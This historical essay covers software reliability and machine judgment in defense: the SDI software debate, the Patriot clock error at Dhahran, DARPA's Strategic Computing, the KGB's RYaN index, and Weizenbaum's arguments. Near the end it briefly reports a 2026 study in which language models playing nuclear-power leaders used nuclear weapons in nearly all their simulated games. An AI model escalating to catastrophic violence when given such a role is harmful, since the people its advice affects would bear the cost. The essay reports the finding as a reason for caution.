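Some people hoped that newer techniques would avoid these difficulties. Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". The first covered any program that solved a problem that had once required human intelligence. He admired some of this work but found no common technique in it that SDI could borrow. The second covered rule-based programs such as expert systems, which he thought dangerous. The experts' rules turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers added a new rule whenever the old ones missed a case, until nobody could predict when the program would fail.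 Some of SDI's tasks also had no experts to copy, and Parnas asked whether anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

This argument is against the AI of 1985. Current systems mostly learn from data, so they do not need an expert to state his rules. But a system that learned to recognise warheads would still need data about decoys the enemy had kept secret, and its developers would have just as much trouble predicting when it would fail.

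With automatic programming, a person would write only the specification and a computer would produce the program. Parnas had heard this promised throughout his career. In the 1940s Saul Gorn, who worked at an Army weapons-testing site, used the term for a system that saved programmers from punching the holes in paper tape themselves. Later it meant languages such as FORTRAN. Each of these made programs easier to write, which reduced errors. But people make mistakes in specifications too, and for SDI they lacked the information to write a specification they could trust.

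Parnas rejected verification for the same reason, and also on practical grounds, because SDI's software had to keep working while the enemy destroyed parts of the system. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and its assumptions were extremely unrealistic.

### The case for loosely linked parts

The panel continued without Parnas and reported in December 1985. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software could be built with technology that engineers could develop in the next several years.

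The panel nevertheless agreed with Parnas on many points. Its members accepted that there were "inflexible limits" to how complex and how reliable software could be, and they did not expect radical new programming methods to overcome them. They criticized contractors who designed the sensors and weapons first and left the software until last. They also conceded that nobody could run a full-scale test short of war. They proposed redesigning the defense so that it needed simpler software.

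An earlier government study had described an ideal system in which every computer shared complete information about every object in flight. The Eastport Study Group preferred a hierarchy, like a chain of command. Each weapon satellite could reach about 2,000 kilometres, enough to cover some 2.5% of the Earth's surface. Nearby satellites would form a "battle group", which would track and attack the objects within its reach and pass only a summary up the hierarchy. Satellites would join and leave groups as they orbited. The top level would keep overall command and assess the attack as a whole.

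Such groups would not have to agree on everything. If two satellites fire at the same missile, the only harm is a wasted shot, whereas a bank's computers must record every transaction because a single missing one makes the accounts wrong. The panel found that the tight coordination needed to avoid wasted shots and ensure that someone fired at every target improved performance by only about 20%. Designers could therefore do without much of that coordination and, presumably, make up the loss with more weapons.

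This would also make the system easier to test. The panel observed that nobody had tested the whole American nuclear missile force at once either. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners can expect about 80% of such missiles to do so in a war, since one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. If battle groups were equally independent, tests of a few would indicate how well all of them would perform. The panel also wanted to run the real software through a very large number of simulated battles and to feed simulated data to satellites already in orbit. Simulated data had caused NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, so engineers would have had to keep it apart from real data far more reliably in a system that could shoot.

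The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, similarly argued in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* that critics were imagining a single huge program in one command center. It said that many small computers with separate programs would be less vulnerable to a catastrophic failure.

The comparison with missiles holds only if the groups fail independently. Groups running the same program would share its faults, and a decoy that fooled one would probably fool them all. Some links between groups also had to remain, because the panel wanted tight coordination for central command and for combining data from several sensors, and looser coordination for choosing targets in mid-flight.

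Parts that each work properly can also fail in combination. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its legs produced a brief, normal signal when they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed, although the legs and the software had both met their requirements. Tests of one battle group at a time would miss this kind of fault between groups. Fewer links between groups would at least leave fewer places for such faults.

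The two sides also judged missile defense by different standards. Parnas asked whether a defense could make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Eastport Study Group wanted a defense good enough to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed, and it did not expect the first versions to be close to perfect. A defense that stopped half the warheads would fail Parnas's test but might pass the panel's, so both sides could have been right.

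### McCarthy's drafts

John McCarthy of Stanford presumably wrote the three draft replies to SDI's critics that he kept in his computer files. The first, *Computing for SDI* (July 1985), replied to Parnas and CPSR that no law of computer science made it impossible to verify even the most complex programs.

The magazine *Science* had by then quoted the computer scientist Anthony Ralston, who saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. In an August draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), McCarthy replied that no principle of computer science set any such limit. AT&T's telephone-switching program had close to 50 million lines and was a success. He thought that large projects succeeded when they had a clear plan, adequate management and enough resources. He also thought that his colleagues were exaggerating the relevance of their technical knowledge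 to support a political cause.

In a new draft from December, again called *Statement on SDI* (1985), he proposed a survey of earlier large projects to find out what share of their failures, delays, cost overruns and total costs came from software. His impression, based only on reading the newspapers, was that hardware caused far more of the trouble and cost far more. If so, a project that depended unusually heavily on software could afford to spend much more on getting it right.

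McCarthy was right that nobody had proved the software impossible. Parnas's case rested mainly on experience and on the particular demands of missile defense, though he also thought software would always differ fundamentally from other engineering. The proposed survey was sensible, but it would have covered projects whose engineers could test and repair their work. The telephone network is a weak precedent for the same reason, since AT&T could correct its program while millions of people were using it.

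### The 1988 assessment

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on scientific questions, to study SDI, including its software. The office's advisory panel included Parnas, Richard Garwin, and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found a "significant probability" that the defense would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real war. The office used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously, and it defined a catastrophic failure as the loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, based on a Washington Post report, reported that such a failure was likely. That goes further than the finding, because a failure with a 10% chance of happening in a nuclear war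 would be worth taking seriously but not likely.

The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the long-distance telephone network, McCarthy's example, had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. It found no adequate model for SDI in that network, in air traffic control, in an earlier American missile defense or in the Navy's Aegis system. The United States had experience only with software for terminal defense, which shoots at warheads as they come down near their targets. Adding defenses against missiles in mid-course would probably make the software more complex than that of any existing system. The office thought the system might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests.

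SDI officials answered that they could manage the software problems and test the system adequately. They said the United States had deployed other weapons, including the Minuteman missile and Aegis, without testing them as complete systems.

The officials were also planning a much less ambitious defense than Reagan had described. The office estimated that their first phase might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them, depending partly on Soviet countermeasures. It said SDI's managers had never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield.

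The United States never built the system, so neither side's claims were tested directly. The system's absence is not evidence that Parnas was right about the software, because nobody finished writing it.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

A much smaller missile defense failed in combat on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

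After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next and processed signals only from the range gate, a small area around that point. If it found an object there, it treated the object as a Scud. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time, which the computer's clock counted in tenths of a second.

To turn the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has an endless string of digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the string short. This made its value for a tenth of a second too small by about 9.54 × 10<sup>−8</sup> seconds. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error grows to:

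3,600,000 × 9.54 × 10<sup>−8</sup> ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. The General Accounting Office calculated how far the range gate would move:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, a Scud would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its computer was searching the wrong part of the sky.

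The error would have mattered little in the war the Patriot's designers expected. They built it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and they assumed crews would move it every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles an hour.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, when Israeli users sent data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after the system had run for eight hours. Army officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running the system for so long, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned other users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Crews could have reset the clock by turning the system off and on again,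 which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Verification might have helped here. If the specification had required the clock to stay accurate to a hundredth of a second for 100 hours, any attempt at a proof would have failed and exposed the rounding error. But the designers' model assumed that the battery would move every few hours, which made the error look harmless and gave them little reason to require 100 hours of accuracy.

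The case supports Parnas more clearly on repair. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict as it learned more about the Scud from each launch, but the fix for the clock error still arrived a day late. SDI's programmers would have had no earlier attacks to learn from. Dhahran also gives the Eastport group some support, because one battery's clock error would not have spread to the five others defending the area. But any of those batteries with the same software would have drifted by the same amount if its crew had left it running as long.

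### Golden Dome and safety cases

Ralston's doubts about a program of ten million lines are less convincing now that cars contain more than 100 million lines of software, according to Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. She also cites the Space Shuttle's onboard software, which had extraordinarily few errors in flight, as evidence that reliable software is technically possible. Parnas's objections have held up better, because millions of drivers use car software every day and carmakers can correct its faults, while a missile-defense system would not get that kind of regular use.

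His objections apply to Golden Dome, the missile defense that President Donald Trump announced in May 2025. Trump put its cost at $175 billion and said it would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. The plan includes interceptors in space that would attack missiles soon after launch, so people would again have only minutes to take part. Modern computers can run far more simulated battles than the Eastport group could have hoped for. But engineers still cannot test the defense against a full-scale nuclear attack, and they still have to guess what decoys an enemy will use.

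Leveson would keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether. She accepts only the most rigorous development methods for such systems and does not think anyone can show that AI is trustworthy enough, now or in the foreseeable future.

Engineers who cannot prove that a system is safe sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases are long established in industries such as nuclear power, and AI developers have begun to draft them for advanced systems. A safety case covers some of what a proof leaves out, because its writers must state and defend their assumptions about the setting. A safety case for the Patriot could have stated that crews would move the battery every few hours, and an officer at Dhahran could have compared that with how long his own battery had been running.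 The writers can still address only the dangers they have thought of.

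## Computer judgment in war planning: Strategic Computing and the Soviet RYaN model

In the early 1980s the US Defense Department hoped to build programs that could handle unforeseen situations, and its plans relied heavily on expert systems. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, already had a computer model that was supposed to show when the United States might be tempted to attack. The model reduced the balance of power to a single number.

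### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system keeps a list of facts about the current case and a list of if-then rules collected from specialists. It compares the facts with the "if" part of each rule, a step called matching. When a rule matches, the program adds the "then" part to its facts. The new fact may make another rule match, so the program repeats the process, called chaining, until no rule has anything to add. A program can also chain backwards, starting from a question such as whether a patient has pneumonia and looking for rules that would answer it.

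*Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes how one side's computer-controlled radar failed in a then-recent war. The radar was supposed to track any aircraft automatically. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that suddenly turned in four different directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four.

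The plan does not describe that radar as an expert system, but a small invented one could fail in the same way. Suppose it has three rules:

1. If several aircraft are flying close together at the same speed, they are a group.
2. If a group is heading for the radar site, it is a raid.
3. If there is a raid, aim the radar at the centre of the group.

Four aircraft approach close together. The first rule matches and adds the fact that they are a group, which makes the second rule match, and then the third. The radar aims at the centre of the group. When the aircraft separate, the first rule no longer matches, but the program has no rule for removing its earlier conclusion, so the radar keeps pointing at the empty sky between them.

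The program gives no warning because it has no rule for detecting when its rules no longer fit the situation. A person watching the screen would see at once that the group had split up. AI researchers call such a program brittle, meaning that it works well on the cases its rules cover but can fail badly just outside them. Borenstein (1989), in *My life as a NATO collaborator*, pointed out that expert systems could diagnose a patient's illness without understanding what a patient was, so they could not spot even grotesque errors.

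DARPA expected expert systems to make such failures easier to correct. Programmers at home had taken several days to fix the radar's software and get it to the field. With an expert system, an officer could ask which rules had led to a decision and quickly add another, such as "If the aircraft in a group turn in different directions, follow each one separately." That would have been a real advantage, but someone would still have had to lose four aircraft and work out why before adding the rule. The example shows how people could repair an expert system after a surprise, but not that the system could handle the surprise itself.

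### The Strategic Computing plan

DARPA published its plan on 28 October 1983 and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. Congress approved the program, and President Reagan signed the bill that December. Japan had recently started its own program to build advanced computers. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that the agency's director, Robert Cooper, admitted using fear of Japanese competition to win the money.

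The plan proposed an application for each of three armed services:

| Application | What it was supposed to do | Estimated number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle (Army) | Travel up to 50 km across country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, then identify targets and report | 6,500 for navigation |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Monitor the aircraft, advise on tactics and take over routine tasks | Several thousand for the basic flight systems alone |
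| Battle management (Navy) | Forecast what the enemy would do, compare responses and draft orders for a carrier group | 20,000 |

Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules on average and could process 50 to 100 rules a second, but the vehicle would need to process 7,000 a second.

The battle management system would have recommended a course of action, and the commander would have chosen. The pilot's associate could also have acted on its own if the pilot had arranged it beforehand, for example by adjusting the controls after wing damage. The vehicle would have been an autonomous decision system, at least in its driving. DARPA also imagined fully autonomous vehicles that could carry out attacks.

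DARPA's case for Strategic Computing began with the speed of modern weapons. Faster battles made armed forces depend more on computers, but battles were also becoming less predictable, and existing programs were too inflexible to cope. Commanders therefore had to rely on people, who already had more information than they could handle. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed much more capable computers. Its extreme example was defense against nuclear missiles, in which "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems" even though the decisions would be complex and hard to predict.

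### The critics' objection

Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman of CPSR answered the plan in an assessment that Computers and People reprinted in 1985. DARPA had reasoned that since neither people nor existing computers could make reliable decisions in a fast and unpredictable war, a better computer was the solution. The three rejected that conclusion and thought there might be no way to make such decisions reliably. They did not object to AI research, or to military projects as such.

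The three critics pointed out, as Smith had in his paper on correctness, that computers lacked the common sense people use to fill gaps in their instructions, so unexpected events were likely to make expert systems behave strangely. Yet DARPA wanted the new machines precisely because war was full of unexpected events, the situations in which they would be least reliable.

They also thought AI researchers hid their failures by changing what words meant. When a program turned out not to "understand" or "reason", researchers began using those words for whatever it could do. A senator who read that a machine could reason might then expect far more from it than its designers did.

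At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Cooper and other officials acknowledged that a space-based defense might have to fire before anyone could consult the White House. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake," Cooper said. Biden replied that the answer had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the program.

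DARPA's better argument was that a pilot's associate could help an overloaded pilot without always being right, and that a vehicle that took a wrong turn would do limited damage. None of the three applications was a nuclear command system. The critics' objection applies much more strongly to the plan's remarks on missile defense, where one bad decision could be irreversible, than to a truck's navigation program.

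### How the vehicle performed

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the autonomous vehicle and tested it near Denver. It was a box on eight wheels, about three metres high, with a video camera at the front and racks of computers inside. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, it followed a paved road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h, slower than walking pace. The rules allowed it to drive without the camera for up to a quarter of the distance when its vision system failed, but it covered 870 metres using the camera.

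This was real progress. DARPA claimed that no autonomous vehicle had ever driven even a hundredth as fast, and its 1983 plan had described a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre it moved down a corridor. In November 1985 the vehicle passed a harder test that included a sharp curve, a turn at the end and speeds of up to 10 km/h on straight stretches. The vehicle was still far from driving across open country at 60 km/h.

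The vehicle's problems show brittleness in an image-processing program. Roland and Shiman report that the vehicle could behave differently from one test to the next as the light changed. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, and dirt tracked onto the road by other vehicles confused it. In autumn, the lower sun glittered off polished pebbles in the road surface.

The University of Maryland wrote a series of programs to find the road. Under some conditions, the first calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself. The second worked only on flat ground because it assumed the ground was always flat. The third could handle hills but not curves. The fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Each improvement dealt with a condition that an earlier program had left out, which engineers usually discovered by watching the vehicle go wrong.

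Not every difficulty came from brittleness, since faster computers would have solved the fourth program's problem. DARPA's contracting also caused difficulties. The agency planned to use basic vision research to supply the vehicle's software, but it funded that research last. MIT did not get its vision contract until August 1985, three months after the first demonstration. Extra public demonstrations pushed Martin Marietta towards equipment it could buy immediately.

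DARPA ended the vehicle project in the late 1980s, and none of the three applications entered service in the form the plan had described. The Navy tested some of the battle management work at its Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii. A later DARPA-backed program, DART, was more successful and helped planners schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. Transport scheduling suited a computer much better than forecasting an enemy's intentions, because planners knew what they had to move and could check a schedule before using it.

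### When a recommendation becomes an order

In September 1987 Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a pacifist, advised a NATO workshop on command computers. Some participants wanted to add an expert system that would tell operators what to do when they asked for help. Borenstein imagined an operator with a few seconds to respond who presses the help button and is told to press the red button. If operators always follow such advice, he argued, the computer controls the weapon almost as completely as if there were no operator.

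Borenstein asked a civilian who was building a help system of this kind whether it would be more likely than an ordinary one to give catastrophically wrong advice. The man said it probably would, "if you were interested in that sort of question." The officers were interested in it, and when another civilian dismissed one of Borenstein's concerns as too improbable to discuss, they insisted that even unlikely failures mattered when the consequences were so serious.

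The older systems were hard to use, which was an accidental safeguard. A retired British air commodore told Borenstein that officers had to type cryptic codes to get even simple information, and that most senior officers were reluctant to rely on the computers in a crisis. A system that was easier to use would have removed one reason for their caution without necessarily giving better advice.

### How the KGB measured the danger

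The Soviet model was part of the RYaN program, the search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. The main public account of the model is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review declassified in 2015. The review relies on intelligence sources, some still blacked out, and was written without access to the model itself.

According to the review, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo, the small group that ran the Soviet Union, reportedly received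 results monthly.

The model set the total power of the United States at 100 and measured Soviet power against it. The KGB's specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. At first, some in the KGB hoped that technical progress would raise the Soviet score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. The review gives no earlier scores.

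Nobody has published the individual weights either, but a simplified, invented version shows how much they could matter. Suppose the model has only three factors and calculates:

index = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*s*<sub>3</sub>

Each *s* is Soviet strength on one factor, with the United States at 100, and each *w* is the weight given to that factor.

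| Factor | Soviet strength | Weights that favour armed forces | Weights that favour economy and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 90 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Economy | 40 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Technology | 30 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Index** | | **63** | **46** |

The same Soviet Union is safe in one column and close to the critical threshold in the other. Samuel's program could correct its weights by playing more checkers, but the KGB had no past nuclear wars it could use to correct its own. Factories and raw materials had mattered enormously between 1941 and 1945, but would matter much less in a war that might last only a few hours.

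Fixing American power at 100 also meant that the Soviet score could fall while Soviet strength grew, if American strength grew faster. If Soviet strength grew by 5% and American strength by 20%, a score of 60 would fall to 52.5, closer to the danger zone.

The KGB analysts' most important assumption, made before any calculation, was that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The index measured relative strength, so even a perfectly accurate value could not show whether an American president wanted a war. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had atomic weapons. Anyone who read 45 as a sign of danger was relying on the analysts' assumption about American intentions.

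### Did the number frighten Soviet leaders?

The review suggested that the model might have appealed to the Politburo because most top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and that an accurate model would have given real cause for concern. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still have made an attack dangerous for the United States.

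If the index did convince leaders that an attack was becoming more likely, it would have made false alarms more dangerous, as a crisis would. Petrov's superiors would have found a warning like the one he received more credible, even though the model contained no information about whether that warning was real.

However, the evidence that leaders acted on the score is weak. One passage in the review, with its source blacked out, describes a Soviet attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no sign that the model was connected to military plans, and said its influence on the Politburo was "not clear".

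Soviet officials had many other reasons to be afraid. In October 1980, a Soviet military intelligence document interpreted a new American nuclear strategy as preparation for a sudden first strike. Before 1980, Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be ready to launch within four hours, but by some point between 1982 and 1985 they could launch within 20 minutes. These changes suggest the fear was real, but they do not show that a computer caused it.

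Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack, especially during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that practised the release of nuclear weapons. The review concluded that the fear was genuine, and the National Security Archive (2015) accepted that conclusion when it published the text. Two years earlier, the Archive had quoted historians who called research on the war scare "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". It then believed that Soviet leaders were both exaggerating and truly afraid. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* adds that most of the newly available East German and KGB files on RYaN do not discuss Able Archer.

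DARPA promised machines with judgment and could not deliver them, but its engineers found out quickly because they could see when a vehicle misjudged the road and drove off it. The KGB's model may have worked exactly as its designers wanted, but it presented their assumptions to Soviet leaders as a measurement, and events could hardly show that it was wrong. If the score was 45 one month and no attack came, someone who believed in the model could conclude that Soviet vigilance had prevented one.

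### Decision support in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces are now buying tools that do some of what DARPA wanted from battle management. In 2025 NATO acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help officers find targets and plan operations. That year the Pentagon hired Scale AI to develop Thunderforge, which uses language models to help draft and compare military plans. Language models can respond to far more unexpected situations than expert systems could, but they can still give wrong advice without warning. Few independent tests of the systems in service are public, and in May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to cut about half its staff. Outside researchers mostly test commercial models in simulated crises. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported that three such models, playing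 the leaders of rival nuclear powers, had used nuclear weapons in nearly all their games. That is a reason for caution about the models' advice, but it doesn't show how officers using Maven or Thunderforge would act, or whether they would notice a bad recommendation in time.

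## Programs nobody understands and decisions machines should not make

Officers can judge a computer's recommendation better if they know how the computer reached it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that nobody understood how many large programs reached their results, and that institutions obeyed them anyway. He also argued that machines should not make certain decisions even if they made them well. A program that could explain its results would partly answer the first argument, which is practical, but not the second, which is moral.

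In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum did not separate the problem of programs nobody understands from that of decisions machines should not make, and even sympathetic readers found the book difficult. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976) that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" obscured its important concerns. Sarasin (2022), rereading the whole book more than 40 years later, found it sweeping and contradictory.

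### The practical argument

Over the years, many programmers add features to a large program or fix its faults, then move on to other jobs. A fix that makes sense by itself may break something another programmer wrote. A program with 100 patches has 4,950 pairs of patches that might interfere with each other, and one with 1,000 has 499,500. Eventually nobody can say why the program gives the answers it does. Weizenbaum thought people might never understand such programs, which went further than Wiener's fear that they would understand their machines too late.

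By then the organisation depends on the program. In the trade-magazine column *Good Data Going Bad* (Tebbutt, 1984), the journalist David Tebbutt summarised Weizenbaum's view that people could not dismantle such systems without replacing them with even more advanced ones, whose consequences nobody could foresee either. In his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan drew out another part of the argument, that managers and physicians who cannot see the basis for a program's decision stop feeling responsible for the results.

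Weizenbaum took one example from the Vietnam War. As Tebbutt retold it, American aircraft secretly bombed targets in Cambodia. When someone entered the coordinates, a local computer identified the targets as illegitimate and substituted legitimate ones in Vietnam before sending the details to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's computer then produced summaries that "proved" there had been no illicit raids, and people believed them because they came from a computer.

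The example shows how readily people trust a computer's output, but the program was not incomprehensible. Somebody had arranged the substitution deliberately. In 1973 a former Air Force major, Hal Knight, told the Senate that he had falsified reports of raids on Cambodia under orders. Other people deceived those who read the summaries, and could have done so just as well using a program whose code was easy to understand.

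ELIZA is similarly weak evidence about programs nobody understands, because Weizenbaum understood it completely. Its users trusted it too much because they didn't know how simple it was. It looked for a keyword in what the user had typed, split the sentence around it, changed the pronouns and put the remaining words into a stock phrase. A rule could turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" without any representation of what unhappiness is. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying conversation between people and machines, including how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, and had not meant to invent a chatbot. He was shocked by how readily people confided in the program, and by other reactions to it. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, therapists suggested automating therapy,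 and some people thought ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language.

Two reviewers accepted that complex programs were hard to understand but did not think people had to give them up. Buchanan thought a program was more dangerous in the hands of a poor manager than in those of a competent one, who would understand the basis for its decisions and remain willing to override it. He also thought a program became less dangerous in anyone's hands if it could show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and he called the lack of such programs a great shortcoming. At Stanford he was helping to develop MYCIN, an expert system for treating infections, which could list the rules that had led to its advice.

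The geneticist Joshua Lederberg went further in a review of the same title, where he thought some problems were too complex for programs written out in detail by people. Programmers would have to start a program and let it grow, and they should then treat it as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". People come to trust many medicines this way, without fully understanding how they work. The approach works less well where experience is rare or even one failure is unacceptable, which was Parnas's objection to missile-defense software.

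### The moral argument

In the book, Weizenbaum wrote that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain, a passage he quoted to McCarthy in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976). But he argued that people learn from living among other people from childhood, while a computer would learn in some other way. Its intelligence would therefore always be alien to human intelligence in some human affairs, however great it became.

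Buchanan tried to reduce the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that nobody can describe in a language.
3. Therefore it is wrong to hand computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

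The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers.

Buchanan doubted that the first premise was easy to apply. Voting works because officials count ballots without knowing whose they are, and nobody complains that the count treats voters as less than whole persons. Similarly, a judge who knows more about a defendant's life may be more merciful or more prejudiced. Weizenbaum accepted that surgeons could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance from the patient. He asked only that the surgeon stay aware of the patient as a whole person "somewhere in his inner being", and that nobody lead the patient to see himself as an object.

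Lederberg found the second premise the most persuasive part of the book. He agreed that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of being human, and he thought it neither likely nor desirable that machines would get that experience. He added that people should apply the same standard when choosing human moral leaders. But he rejected Weizenbaum's claim that no one could ever understand the human brain, because biologists had once made the same claim about the chemistry of reproduction, and their belief had delayed the discovery of how DNA works.

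Weizenbaum criticized people who reasoned like machines as well as machines themselves. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not feel able to oppose it on moral grounds. They instead proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. Weizenbaum called this habit of mind the "imperialism of instrumental reason", in which people ask how to reach a goal efficiently and stop asking whether they should pursue it.

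### McCarthy's review

McCarthy circulated drafts of a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in the spring of 1976. In the March draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made it hard to identify a definite viewpoint. He listed what seemed to be the book's main claims, and Weizenbaum answered five of them in April.

| McCarthy's reading of the book | Weizenbaum's answer | Which argument it concerns |
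|---|---|---|
| Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people | He had set no limit, but their intelligence would be alien | Moral |
| There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do | This was genuinely a main point | Moral |
| Science has led people to a wrong view of the world | Any view becomes impoverished when people accept no other | Neither directly |
| Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge | People know who their children are without it | Moral, indirectly |
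| Certain people and institutions are bad | Some AI researchers' views are dangerous, and the Defense Department is on the whole bad | Neither |

None of the five is about programs that nobody understands. McCarthy came closest in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976), where he wrote that he blamed the assumptions, not logic, when the Defense Department put wrong assumptions into a program and got wrong answers. That is reasonable when someone can find the assumptions, but the practical argument is about programs in which nobody can find them.

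On the first point, McCarthy answered that different experience need not prevent understanding, because people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. His example is good evidence that understanding does not depend on having the usual senses. But Weizenbaum was thinking of experiences that deaf and blind people share with everyone else, such as having parents, getting hungry and knowing that they will die.

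The two men disagreed most directly over psychotherapy by computer, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had worked on at Stanford. McCarthy saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object. McCarthy answered that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. By the same reasoning, treatment by computer would not be a cure if it damaged patients in the way Weizenbaum feared. Researchers could look for such damage using medicine's usual precautions for testing side effects.

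This is a strong reply because it turns much of the moral argument into a question that a trial could answer. A trial could show whether patients were harmed, but not whether the practice would change everyone's idea of what a human being is, which was Weizenbaum's other fear. McCarthy had no actual program to defend. He thought work on one was premature until people understood mental processes better, but he objected to calling the research "obscene" in principle.

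Buchanan also asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing an obscenity. Weizenbaum's criteria were vague. According to Buchanan, Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce work that amounted to an attack on life itself, work that put machines in the place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. Buchanan pointed out that this last rule would cover research on energy, transport and almost anything else of interest. Weizenbaum wanted each scientist to obey his own inner voice, but Buchanan was not reassured by the idea of other scientists obeying theirs.

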